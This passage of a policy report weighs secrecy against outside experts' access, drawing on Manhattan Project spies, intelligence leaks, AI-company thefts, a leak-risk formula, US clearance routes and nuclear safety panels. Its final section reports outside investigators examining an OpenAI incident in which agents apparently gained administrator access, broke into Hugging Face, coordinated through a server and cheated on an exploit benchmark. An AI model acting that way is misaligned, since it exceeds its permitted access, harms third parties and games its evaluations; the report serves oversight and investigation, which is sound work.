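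The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartments had delayed the bomb by 18 months, because "the two two's were in a different compartment" and nobody could put them together. Szilard strongly disliked the policy, and his estimate can't be verified. James Franck, another physicist who disliked it, conceded that the Army had to be strict but thought it had paid a "stiff price" in lost time and wasted talent. British officials complained that the Americans used the policy as an excuse to withhold information from them.

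### The spies at Los Alamos and elsewhere

Los Alamos was more open than the rest of the project. Its senior scientists wore white badges that admitted them to Oppenheimer's regular lectures on the project's progress and problems, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). The laboratory still had internal divisions. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a memo in which Oppenheimer looked for a middle way between Groves's rule and the free exchange that most of the scientists wanted.

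Historians now know of four Soviet spies there. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were physicists, David Greenglass was an Army machinist, and Oscar Seborer was an Army technician whose spying became public only in 2019. The project's counterintelligence agents discovered none of them until after the war. In a presentation, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2020) argues that the spies helped Stalin get the bomb and so accelerated the arms race.

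The divided sites leaked secrets as well as the open laboratory. The Soviets had sources at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley by late 1942, and again about a year and a half later. In Chicago, a Soviet agent had obtained considerable technical information by April 1944. At Oak Ridge, where the Army enforced its rules strictly, George Koval spied undetected, and most people first heard of him when Russia honored him in 2007. Koval's job in radiation safety took him from building to building, which illustrates the risk of giving safety staff wider access than their colleagues.

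The sites also held different secrets. Los Alamos designed the bomb, so the Soviets had the most reason to look for sources there, and they might have done equally well even if Oppenheimer had cancelled every lecture. The known cases don't give a reliable count of spies either, because the Army caught the Berkeley and Chicago spies during the war and missed the others. Comparing the sites therefore can't show how much openness added to the losses.

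Comparing the four Los Alamos spies is more informative, because they worked at the same laboratory and for the same foreign power. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Fuchs did by far the most damage and knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb, while Seborer had only a limited view of the project. Some people have called Seborer the most damaging, but Carr and McGehee (2021), in *The fourth atomic spy*, find that laboratory documents suggest otherwise. Fuchs's skill as a physicist explains some of the difference, but Seborer's limited access also restricted what he could hand over.

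Fuchs knew about the implosion bomb because he had helped to develop it. He would have had access to it even under the strictest version of Groves's rule. Compartments protect well against a spy at the edge of a project but poorly against one at the center, so the risk from an outside expert depends heavily on where in the project the expert is placed.

### The swing after 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American policy shifted toward sharing intelligence. CIA officers had known since early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, had a US visa, but the FBI began looking for him only in late August 2001. Legal barriers and misunderstandings explain part of that delay. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that need-to-know assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It noted that officials were penalized for sharing too much but not for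 sharing too little, and called for a "need-to-share" culture.

The commission's proposal still restricted some information. It wanted agencies to put the shareable part of a report first and keep details about sources separate, so that a reader who needed more could ask. It also wanted records of who had looked at what.

Agencies widened access to their networks faster than they improved their monitoring. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, including about 250,000 State Department cables. The department had made the cables available on a military network as part of the push for sharing, and it cut the connection after the leak. In 2023 investigators traced secret documents on the chat platform Discord to Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computer systems. The Air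 Force's inspector general found that supervisors had failed to report everything they knew about Teixeira reading intelligence unrelated to the job. Guidance on what need-to-know meant was also inconsistent.

The Manning and Teixeira leaks are strong evidence against giving anyone with the right clearance access to a whole network, but much weaker evidence against showing ten chosen experts one incident file. Neither leaker had been brought in to answer a particular question, and nobody was closely checking what they opened.

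### What thieves have taken from AI companies

An employee committed the clearest proven theft from an AI company. In January 2026 a jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information, some of it about the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. In August the judge let the theft convictions stand but threw out those for economic espionage, because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

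Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding still took thousands of pages, so a competent intelligence service could presumably do better. He joined Google in 2019 and began stealing three years later, while a young Chinese company was recruiting him, so a background check at hiring could not have detected a plan he had not yet formed.

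ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recorder in a conference room, allegedly to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which draws on the Justice Department's press release, says that executives used the room, that the engineer had no authority to enter it, and that staff found the device about two days after it was installed. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that in November prosecutors alleged that the engineer had ties to the Saudi government and had also photographed confidential files. These are still only accusations, but if they are true, the company's internal restrictions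 did some good, because they forced the engineer to plant a device that colleagues could find. If the meetings had been open, the engineer could have attended and remembered what was said.

Neither case involved a proven theft of model weights, but *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, describes 38 ways an attacker might get them. It defines five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Groves would have approved of its advice to keep weights on a small number of monitored systems, let fewer people reach them, and run programs to catch insiders. But the report also recommends hiring outside teams to attack the defenses, so even a project that cares only about security has to trust some outsiders.

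### Which secrets are worth the most

"The secret" of an AI project is really several secrets, and a leak of one may cost far more than a leak of another.

| Secret | What a thief gains | How long it stays valuable | Can a visitor remember it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working copy of the model, which the thief can run without safeguards | Until equally good models are easy to get | No |
| Training methods | A shortcut to a similar model | Until rivals work them out | The main ideas, yes |
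| Capabilities | Knowledge of what to copy or prepare for | Until release or visible use | Yes |
| Incident facts | A weakness to exploit, or embarrassing news | Until someone repairs the weakness, though embarrassment lasts longer | Yes |

Losing the model's weights would probably do the most damage, because nobody can take back a copied file. The weights are also the only secret that an expert cannot memorize. An investigator can question a model on the project's own machines without being able to copy it, so admitting the investigator need not add much risk of losing the weights.

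Training methods are harder to protect because an engineer can memorize an idea and explain it to an outsider, which a physical search can't detect. Some people doubt that such secrets last long. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, argues that rivals learn them anyway. If so, the damage from a leak is limited to the months it saves rivals.

Incident facts usually do the least damage if they leak, though a manager can fairly object that small facts add up. Groves had the same worry about published details, according to Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), a blog post that quotes his memoir. An account of how an agent escaped might reveal which tools it had, how the company trained it to use them, and which defenses failed, so it may need editing before anyone outside the investigation reads it. But the unrepaired weakness,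 which helps attackers most, is no longer useful to them once the project fixes it.

### The cost of ten more people

A simple formula, which extends Conjecture's arithmetic over time, gives the added risk. Suppose each person who knows a secret has the same small chance *p* of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. With *N* people and *t* years, the expected number of leaks is *pNt*, and the chance of at least one is

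*P* = 1 − exp(−*pNt*).

If a project has 500 insiders, a secret that matters for two years, and a leak rate of 0.001, or one person in a thousand each year, then *pNt* is 1 and the chance of a leak is 63.2 percent. Adding ten outside experts from the beginning raises *pNt* to 1.02 and the chance of a leak to 63.9 percent, an increase of about 0.7 percentage points.

This figure makes the experts look slightly safer than they are. The ten alone have a 2 percent chance of leaking, but in most of those cases one of the 500 would have leaked too, so the added risk looks small partly because the secret was already likely to get out. The expected number of leaks is a steadier measure. It rises by 2 percent at any leak rate, because ten is 2 percent of 500, as long as the rate is the same for insiders and outsiders.

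The experts will still know the secret when they go home, so *t* should not be limited to the length of their visit. For a two-week visit, setting *t* to two weeks would put their own chance of a leak at 0.04 percent, about a fiftieth of the right answer. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a study for the Defense Department, lists 62 offenders who had no clearance when they began. Ten of them relied on their memory of secrets they had learned earlier, and two more had kept classified material to sell after losing access. For the same reason, *N* should include former employees who still remember anything useful.

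The time *t* is shorter if the secret expires early, as a password does when someone changes it, or if an expert arrives late and can leak only during the time that remains. If the ten experts join halfway through the two years, they add about 0.4 points.

Whether 0.7 points is too much depends on what the experts can prevent. If a leak would do as much harm as a repeat of the incident, admitting the ten is worthwhile as long as their work reduces the chance of a repeat by more than 0.7 points, which is a very low threshold. If the leak would be a hundred times worse, their work would have to reduce that chance by more than 73 points, and few investigations could be expected to do that. The case for showing outsiders incident facts is therefore much stronger than the case for showing them anything close to the weights.

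### Estimates of the leak rate

The rate of 0.001 is only an illustration, and published estimates of the real rate vary widely. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it from three scandals that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's unsound forensic tests. Grimes assumed that the chance of a leak had reached at least one half by the time of exposure, then calculated the rate from the number of people and years involved. The results ranged from about 4 to about 245 in a million per person per year.

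These are meant as low estimates, because Grimes used generous headcounts, such as the whole staff of the National Security Agency. But he included only scandals that came out, which pushes the estimates up, since nobody can count the ones that stayed secret. The insiders were also exposing what they saw as wrongdoing, which is a different motive from a spy's. Grimes's formula differs a little from the one above because it caps expected leaks at one a year. With 500 people, two years and a rate of 0.001, it gives 54.5 percent, rising to 55.0 percent with ten more people.

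Espionage cases give a much lower rate. Of the 67 Americans in Herbig's study who began spying in 1990 or later, 37 held clearances at the time. FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* put the number of cleared people at about 4.25 million in 2015, down from a peak of 5.1 million in 2013. If the 2015 figure roughly holds from 1990 through 2015, known cases over those 26 years come to about 3 per 10 million cleared people per year.

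| Source of *p* | Rate per person per year | Leak within two years, 500 people | With 510 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known espionage cases | 0.0000003 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Grimes, lowest | 0.000004 | 0.41% | 0.42% |
| Grimes, highest | 0.000245 | 21.7% | 22.1% |
| Illustration | 0.001 | 63.2% | 63.9% |

The espionage rate is surely too low for a frontier AI project. It counts only cases that became public, and some take decades to do so. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez, a lawyer who worked for several American agencies, in 1983, and the public learned of it in 2013. The rate also averages over millions of people whom no foreign service would bother to approach, many of whom know nothing worth buying.

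Wartime Los Alamos is a closer match because it was small and held a secret that a great power badly wanted. If about 3,000 people worked there for two years, a round number used only for scale, four spies would be a rate of roughly 7 in 10,000 a year. That is about 2,000 times the average for cleared Americans and not far below the illustrative rate. One laboratory is weak evidence, but a project that expects attention from foreign intelligence services should probably plan for a rate closer to this one than to the average.

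### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats leaks as independent accidents. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which uses a later version of the Grimes model, states this assumption when it calls the process memoryless. Recruitment doesn't fit the assumption, because a foreign service chooses whom to approach and can use one source to find the next. Among the recruited offenders in Herbig's most recent group, family or friends had brought in 40 percent.

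Outside experts may be attractive targets. They have other jobs, travel to conferences and take their own laptops home, and a crisis may make it obvious who has been called in. If this made each of the ten experts ten times as likely to leak as an insider, the chance of a leak in the project with 500 insiders would rise from 63.2 to 69.9 percent. If the experts were only as likely to leak as insiders, it would rise to 63.9 percent. Experts chosen for their discretion and given access to only one file could also be safer than the average employee. Nobody has published a leak rate for outside safety investigators, so managers can only guess which is right.

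The formula also doesn't account for how much each person knows, so it treats Seborer's leak and Fuchs's as equivalent. Applying it to one secret at a time avoids this. If 500 employees know about an incident, 60 know the training method behind it and 15 can copy the weights, then experts who read only the incident file count only in the first calculation. A project that can't produce these three numbers doesn't know who holds its secrets, which is a larger problem than giving the experts access.

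The objection to outsiders is strongest in a small project. At a leak rate of 0.001 per person per year, a secret that 20 people share for two years has a 3.9 percent chance of leaking. Adding ten people raises the chance to 5.8 percent and the expected number of leaks by half. If those ten are outsiders who are ten times as likely to leak, the chance becomes 21 percent. A manager of such a team therefore has good reason to refuse ten experts. There is less reason to refuse two, who would raise the chance from 3.9 to 4.3 percent at the 0.001 rate.

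## How governments admit outsiders to secrets: emergency disclosure and cleared panels

A government manager who wants to show a secret to two outside experts needs a legal way to do it. A full security clearance takes more than six months on average for a contractor who has never had one. Faster routes exist, but each has conditions that rule out some incidents or experts.

| Route | Usual time | Open to | Main limit |
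|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency disclosure | No fixed wait | Anyone | Requires an imminent threat to life or a need to defend the homeland |
| Transfer of an existing clearance | About 2 days within the Defense Department | People the government has already vetted | A compartment still requires a read-in |
| Interim clearance | About a week in 2022 | US citizens with clean early checks | Interim Secret excludes nuclear Restricted Data |
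| Full Secret, contractors | 197 days | US citizens | Need-to-know still applies |
| Full Top Secret, contractors | 243 days | US citizens | Need-to-know still applies |

### Emergency disclosure

President George W. Bush added an emergency exception to the classification rules in 2003, and Executive Order 13526 kept it as section 4.2(b). It lets the head of an agency, or anyone the head designates, disclose classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible for it when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. A federal regulation, 32 CFR 2001.52, sets the conditions. Both were in force in August 2026. The government's online edition of its regulations included 32 CFR 2001.52 on August 12 (eCFR, *Safeguarding*), and ISOO (2026) applied the order in a notice on August 17.

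The official must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible. Recipients sign a nondisclosure agreement and get a briefing on what is secret and how to protect it. A federal body keeps physical custody of the material in all but the most extraordinary circumstances, so an AI expert would normally read the logs at a government site. The regulation in eCFR then gives the official 72 hours to tell the agency that originated the secret what was disclosed, to whom and why. If the emergency makes that impossible, the limit is 30 days.

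The originating agency does not have to agree first, even if it marked the material as requiring its permission, according to govinfo's text of the order. This could save a lot of time if an AI model at one agency misbehaved while handling another agency's intelligence. Agencies can prepare by naming the officials who may use this power. The Department of Homeland Security has delegated it to certain employees, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule, current to January 2025.

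The main difficulty is deciding whether an incident meets the trigger for emergency disclosure. If an AI agent on a classified network had reached a hospital's power controls, the threat to life would be obvious. If it had spent a month copying files to an unknown server, an official might invoke the defense of the homeland, but a cautious lawyer could easily disagree. After the strike on the school in Minab, an official could have argued that a fault in the targeting software might misdirect the next strike. That argument would have been much weaker once the bombing had stopped, although the need for a diagnosis was just as great.

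The minimum-disclosure rule also suits containment better than diagnosis. An official can tell a network engineer which server to block without explaining what the server is for, but an investigator looking for a cause can't say in advance how little information would be enough.

Officials report these emergency disclosures to the originating agency, not the public, so outsiders have little way of knowing how often anyone uses the power or whether it works well.

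The order lets agencies waive the need-to-know test for historians, former presidents and former senior appointees if a senior official finds in writing that this is consistent with national security. It has no similar waiver for people who investigate accidents, so even a cleared safety expert has to show that a government task requires access to a file.

When two agencies disagree about need-to-know, their heads can refer the matter to the director of ISOO or, for intelligence agencies, to the director of national intelligence. The regulation sets no deadline for an answer. Disputes about a special access program go instead to a senior official who can create such programs and may have created the one in dispute.

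### Read-ins and clearances

Someone who already has a clearance can start much sooner than someone who does not. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government, reports that moving an already vetted person within the Defense Department takes about two days (*Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, 2026). That figure covers moves to the same or a lower level, and whoever controls a compartment can still take as long as they like to read the person in. Agencies can sometimes give a cleared person one-time access to material a level above their clearance, for a short period and a specific purpose.

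In 2013 Reuters reported that the FBI had similarly given temporary clearances to scores of bank executives after a long series of cyberattacks on their banks' websites. The executives went to more than 40 FBI field offices to join a classified video conference about who was responsible. This was a good way to warn many people at once, but an investigation would be harder to run this way because investigators have to go back to the evidence with new questions.

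An interim clearance lets a person start work after a few early checks, while the full investigation continues. *Time-to-Billing on a Cleared Hire*, a recruitment site's guide for employers, cites official data from 2022 in which interim clearances took about seven days on average. An interim clearance can last up to a year without further approval, according to *Interim Security Clearance* from the same site, and that would be long enough for most incidents.

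More recent official figures cover a slightly different step, the preliminary decision that lets someone start work but does not always let them read secrets. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 24 days for this decision in high-risk positions and 11 days in moderate-risk ones, for the quarter that ended in June.

Full clearances take far longer. Official averages for defense contractors in the same quarter, reported by the recruitment site ClearanceJobs, show that an initial Top Secret clearance took 243 days, with 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate the applicant and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance took 197 days, and the decision took about twice as long as the investigation. If much of that time is spent waiting in a queue, an agency that urgently wanted one expert could presumably move that person's file to the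 front.

The council's government-wide figures for the previous quarter are lower, at 148 days for high-risk positions and 85 for moderate-risk ones, but they exclude the slowest tenth of cases and so aren't comparable with the contractors' averages. Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council first published a figure of 104 days for Secret clearances in one quarter and later published 92 for the same quarter without mentioning the revision. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, cites a 2023 review which found that several of seven intelligence organizations did not accurately record how long their clearances took.

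An official at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of the government's background investigations, is more optimistic. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the agency's attempt to have AI make many small decisions and pass the results to a human. Faster checks would help, but the contractors' 243-day average comes from the same quarter as the "months to hours" claim. In September, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, which would probably help with a serious AI break-in, still had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

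An expert who applied for a Top Secret clearance on July 20, 2026, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, would have waited until March 20, 2027, if the process took the average time. That eight-month wait is longer than the six months for which European law requires companies to keep logs.

The expert's employer may need approval too. Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a contractor's staff get no access until the government finds the organization eligible. DCSA's target is to finish this vetting, which includes a check on foreign ownership and influence, within 14 days in 90 percent of cases, but that figure does not describe its current performance. If the expert works for a university laboratory or a small AI safety group, the agency may find it simpler to appoint them as a temporary government employee, who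 can serve up to 130 days a year.

### Nuclear secrets and foreign experts

The eCFR's definition of classified information covers material protected under either Executive Order 13526 or the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act gives nuclear secrets a separate legal basis as Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of their materials and the use of those materials to produce energy. Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, without an official having to classify it.

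The order leaves the Act's requirements in place, so an official can't rely on the order's emergency exception alone to release Restricted Data. The Act normally requires a background investigation first. The Energy Department may make an exception if access is clearly consistent with the national interest, but the agency facing the emergency can't make that decision for it.

An interim Secret clearance does not cover Restricted Data. Some weapon data within that category falls into groups called Sigmas, which have their own rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *COMSEC* (2022) also requires contractors to record which employees may see critical design information. If an AI model gave dangerous advice on a weapons laboratory's network, a language model specialist with a Top Secret clearance from another agency might still not be allowed to read the question the model had answered.

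Citizenship is a harder problem because waiting won't solve it. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, only US citizens qualify for a clearance. Others can get a limited access authorization, which goes no higher than Secret, covers one project and ends when the project does. It does not normally extend to Restricted Data. Many leading AI researchers are foreign nationals, so the person who best understands a fault could easily be someone who isn't allowed to see the evidence of it.

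The emergency rule is broader, because it applies to people who are not routinely eligible and does not mention citizenship. A foreign researcher might therefore be allowed to see a Top Secret log while lives are in danger, but not during the investigation afterwards.

Governments can also vouch for their own experts to other governments. Under a 1958 agreement, Britain and the United States exchange nuclear weapon information through approved people on both sides. Each country relies on the other's vetting, which can fail. Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, came to Los Alamos with a British team in 1944, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe.

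### Specialists cleared before the accident

The Energy Department avoids most of these delays in nuclear weapon accidents by using people who already have the right clearances. Its Accident Response Group draws on weapon designers, explosives experts and radiation specialists from the laboratories and plants that make and maintain the weapons. Most of them are called in from regular jobs that involve the same secrets, so nobody has to establish their need to know during the emergency.

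In September 1980, a technician working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket that pierced a fuel tank. Hours later the missile exploded, killing an airman and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate, and specialists from the weapons laboratories flew in to help the military make it safe to move.

Outsiders had a harder time getting information. In *Command and Control* (2013), a history of American nuclear accidents, the journalist Eric Schlosser recounts that the Air Force would not tell Arkansas officials whether the missile carried a warhead. Vice President Walter Mondale, who was in the state at the time, also had trouble getting an answer. Clearing specialists in advance had allowed them to diagnose the problem, but it had not ensured that outside officials would be told of the danger. Under current Defense Department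 policy, commanders must confirm that a nuclear weapon is present when public safety requires it.

The Energy Department and its laboratories choose the team's members, who may see whatever they need about the damaged weapon. The members report to the officials in charge of the response, who can ignore their advice but would take a considerable risk by doing so. This arrangement saves time, but the members work for the organizations that designed the weapons, so they are not strictly outside experts, and the government has to get an independent view from someone else.

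A similar roster for AI would let agencies clear specialists before an accident, despite the rule that an agency must establish a need for access before it starts to clear anyone. A specialist with an assigned emergency role, regular exercises and a few files to study already has that need. The roster would take resources to maintain, and the specialists would have to keep up with models that change every few months, whereas some nuclear weapons stay in service for decades.

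### The Drell panel, 1990

By 1990 members of Congress had begun to worry that some nuclear weapons might go off in an accident. The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to examine the risk. Sidney Drell of Stanford, a longtime supporter of arms control, led the panel. John Foster had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and was much more favorable to nuclear weapons. Charles Townes had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. All three had long advised the government on secret matters.

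A nuclear weapon contains ordinary explosives that squeeze its core. Under the American standard, if those explosives go off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be below one in a million. Faster computers had recently let the laboratories simulate accidents in three dimensions, and the simulations showed a higher risk for some warheads than earlier calculations had. The panel published this finding in an unclassified report in December 1990.

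It recommended modern electrical safety devices for every weapon, to keep stray current away from the detonators. For weapons carried on aircraft, it also recommended explosives that a fire or a crash would be very unlikely to set off, and cores that could withstand burning fuel.

People inside the program had known about some of the dangers for years. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical parts, had warned the government about older weapons that bombers carried. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles burned for about three hours at an air base in North Dakota while the wind kept the flames away from the weapons. The laboratories' specialists had the clearances and the facts but lacked the authority to make the Air Force act. The Drell panel could tell the public and Congress, which controlled the budget.

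The panel's influence is hard to separate from other causes. In June 1990, six months before the report, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed the type of missile carried by that B-52 from bombers on alert, after the laboratory directors raised the issue. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers themselves off alert and announced deep cuts in short-range weapons. Many of the weapons that worried the panel soon left service, but a lot of them would have been retired anyway because the Cold War was ending.

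The panel had less success with the W88, a new warhead for the Trident II submarine missile. The W88 used conventional explosive, and the warheads sat around the missile's third-stage motor, whose propellant could also detonate. The panel wanted the government to reconsider this design. Safer explosive is heavier for the same effect, so a change would have reduced the missile's range or payload and cost a great deal of money. The Navy kept the design. When the Energy Department began producing refurbished W88s in 2021, it gave them new conventional explosive.

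The W88 is the better test of what advice alone can do, because the safety improvement was expensive and the military still wanted the weapon. The panel could make officials explain a risk but not remove it. Nobody has had a serious accident with a W88, so the Navy may have been right that its handling procedures were enough.

### Naval reactors

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program shows that a secret project can be safe. Its reactors have run for more than 7,000 years combined, and the program reports no reactor accident and no release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. The designs are secret, and small crews of mostly young people work in cramped ships that an enemy might attack.

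The Navy lost two nuclear submarines, Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968, with everyone aboard. Neither loss counts as a reactor accident, but Thresher's reactor probably shut down during the emergency, and the crew could not restart it in time. The Navy later changed its restart procedure. Even so, its reactor safety record is far better than that of the Soviet navy, which was at least as secretive. The Soviet navy had several fatal accidents, including one in August 1985, when a reactor on the submarine K-431 exploded during refueling near Vladivostok and killed ten people.

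Secrecy therefore can't explain the good American safety record, though it evidently didn't prevent it either. A better explanation is how Admiral Hyman Rickover organized the program, which he led from the late 1940s until 1982. One office is responsible for each reactor from design to disposal. Its director serves for eight years, long enough to live with the consequences of a bad decision. The office keeps representatives at shipyards and laboratories who report to headquarters rather than to the local manager. Operators practice on land before they go to sea, and they study the physics of their reactor, the kind of knowledge Feynman had to fight to share with workers at Oak Ridge.

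After the loss of Columbia, the accident board compared NASA with the naval program. The board admired the program for encouraging bad news and minority opinions. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to criticize it themselves. The program keeps its secrets from outsiders but works hard to get technical information to the people inside who need it.

Outsiders review the designs too. The Navy does not need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which supervises civilian reactors, but the program has submitted new designs to the commission's staff and to its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The commissioners choose the committee's members, up to 15 people, many of them from universities and industry. Cleared reviewers read the secret safety analysis in closed sessions and send their findings to the program. The public learns little more than that a review took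 place and its general conclusion.

GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, also inspected the program's laboratories and training reactors, and in 1991 judged their environmental, health and safety practices adequate. This judgment is useful evidence because GAO works for Congress and was finding serious problems elsewhere in the nuclear weapons complex at the time.

These reviewers don't deserve most of the credit. They look at designs every few years, while the program's own inspectors look at its work every day. Naval Reactors can also reject the civilian regulator's advice without losing a license. The reviews probably work well because the program's leaders want to hear about faults. A secret project whose leaders were less receptive might learn much less from the same experts.

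### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body, to oversee the plants and laboratories that make American nuclear weapons. Many of these facilities were old, and the Energy Department had been supervising itself. The president nominates the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The board has its own technical staff, including inspectors stationed at major sites.

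The board can inspect buildings, review records and question people at these facilities. It does not oversee the safety of the weapons themselves or the naval reactor program, but it may see secret weapon information if it needs this to judge a facility's safety. It publishes its letters, recommendations and inspectors' regular site reports after removing anything classified. People who live near a weapons plant can therefore read about a faulty fire system without learning how the weapons work.

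The board sends recommendations to the secretary of energy, who must publicly accept or reject them, but it cannot fine anyone or close a plant. In 2009, for example, it warned that an earthquake followed by a fire at the Los Alamos plutonium building could expose people outside the site to a radiation dose more than 100 times the department's guideline. The department accepted the recommendation. The laboratory was able to remove much of the combustible material quickly, but the work as a whole, which included strengthening the building, took years.

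In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which changed how its staff and contractors were to deal with the board. The order excluded many less hazardous facilities, and its definition of the public left out workers inside a site's boundary. It also let officials withhold drafts and internal deliberations, and routed contractors' answers through the department. Officials said they were replacing a 17-year-old manual, clarifying responsibilities and making sure the department spoke consistently.

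The board objected that the order conflicted with the law and held public hearings. Its staff had already lost access to some safety discussions at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. These staff members had clearances and their job was to study such hazards, so the department's aim was to control unfinished work rather than to guard against spies. That aim is defensible because engineers may speak less freely if a critic is taking notes, but hazards are often easiest to fix before a decision is final.

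Congress sided with the board in December 2019, strengthening its right to prompt access and allowing the secretary to refuse only people who lacked the right clearance or did not need the information for their duties. The department revised its order in June 2020, and the two organizations signed an agreement in 2022 on how to work together. The board regained most of its access, but the new law took 19 months, and access delayed that long during an AI incident would be almost useless to investigators.

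### Whether the panels are too small, slow or dependent

The government's arrangements for reviewing secret nuclear work differ most in who controls the reviewers:

| Reviewers | Who picks them | Whom they may tell | Who can refuse them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident Response Group | Energy Department and its laboratories | Officials running the response | Those same officials |
| Drell panel | A House committee | The committee, and the public in unclassified form | Departments holding the files, at the risk of a fight with Congress |
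| Reviewers of naval reactors | The civilian nuclear regulator | Mainly the naval program | The naval program, which need not ask for a review |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | President and Senate | Energy secretary, Congress and the public, without classified details | Energy secretary, on narrow grounds since 2019 |

The panel's small size is the least serious objection. Three physicists were enough to review nuclear weapon safety because the laboratories did the calculations and the panel only had to request and judge them. A small panel also adds little to the risk of a leak. But its findings depend heavily on who the members are. People with the right clearances have often spent their careers in the same laboratories and may share the same blind spots. Drell and Foster disagreed about a good deal of nuclear policy, so their agreement on safety carried more weight than agreement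 among three former colleagues would have.

Cleared panels can be slow, which matters more at some stages of a response than at others. A panel like Drell's would be too slow to stop an AI agent that was breaking into computers, but a few months may be acceptable for diagnosis if someone preserves the evidence. Standing bodies can respond faster because their members already know the system and who works on it. The safety board's resident inspectors can raise a concern in days, even if the department takes years to act on a formal recommendation. The standing panel that the Holloway report proposed for military operations would have had the same advantage.

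Dependence on the host is harder to fix. All of these reviewers rely on the people they review for documents, and most rely on the same government for their clearances. An official who can't legally refuse access can still delay or answer only the exact question asked. The reviewers' appointments are also vulnerable. In 2017 the safety board's chairman, Sean Sullivan, proposed to the White House budget office that the administration abolish the board. Congress kept it, but its seats have often been empty, and it needs three members for a quorum.

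The board survived both Sullivan's proposal and Order 140.1 because a statute established it and gave it the right to see documents, so it had somewhere to take its complaint. The naval program's reviewers have no comparable right, but they have managed without one because the program has kept inviting them. Outsiders who depend on an invitation, as embedded assessors at AI companies do, could lose their access after an embarrassing accident if the host no longer wants them there.

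## Outside investigators inside AI companies

OpenAI invited outside investigators in after the Hugging Face break-in, while its own inquiry was still under way. On July 29, 2026, nine days after learning that its agents were responsible, it reached an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR started work at OpenAI's offices that evening, along with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Their investigation is the best test so far of how much outside experts can learn inside an AI company during a crisis.

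### The terms

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They took no payment, though OpenAI let them use its models for free, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

OpenAI chose the period the researchers could study, June 26 to July 13. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access that day to the server that agents later used as a message board. The researchers had no mandate to check whether this was the first time. The last serious attack on Hugging Face took place on the end date, which matched what the researchers saw in the transcripts.

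The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym benchmark contributed. The first six resembled questions that METR had published a day earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh, and it had an interest in the answer because a badly designed test would take some of the blame off its model. The question was still fair, because the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be hacked in the way the task requires, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks.

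The agreement left out how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. The researchers could therefore establish what the agents did and what they wrote about their reasons, but not why OpenAI had produced such a model or why it noticed so late.

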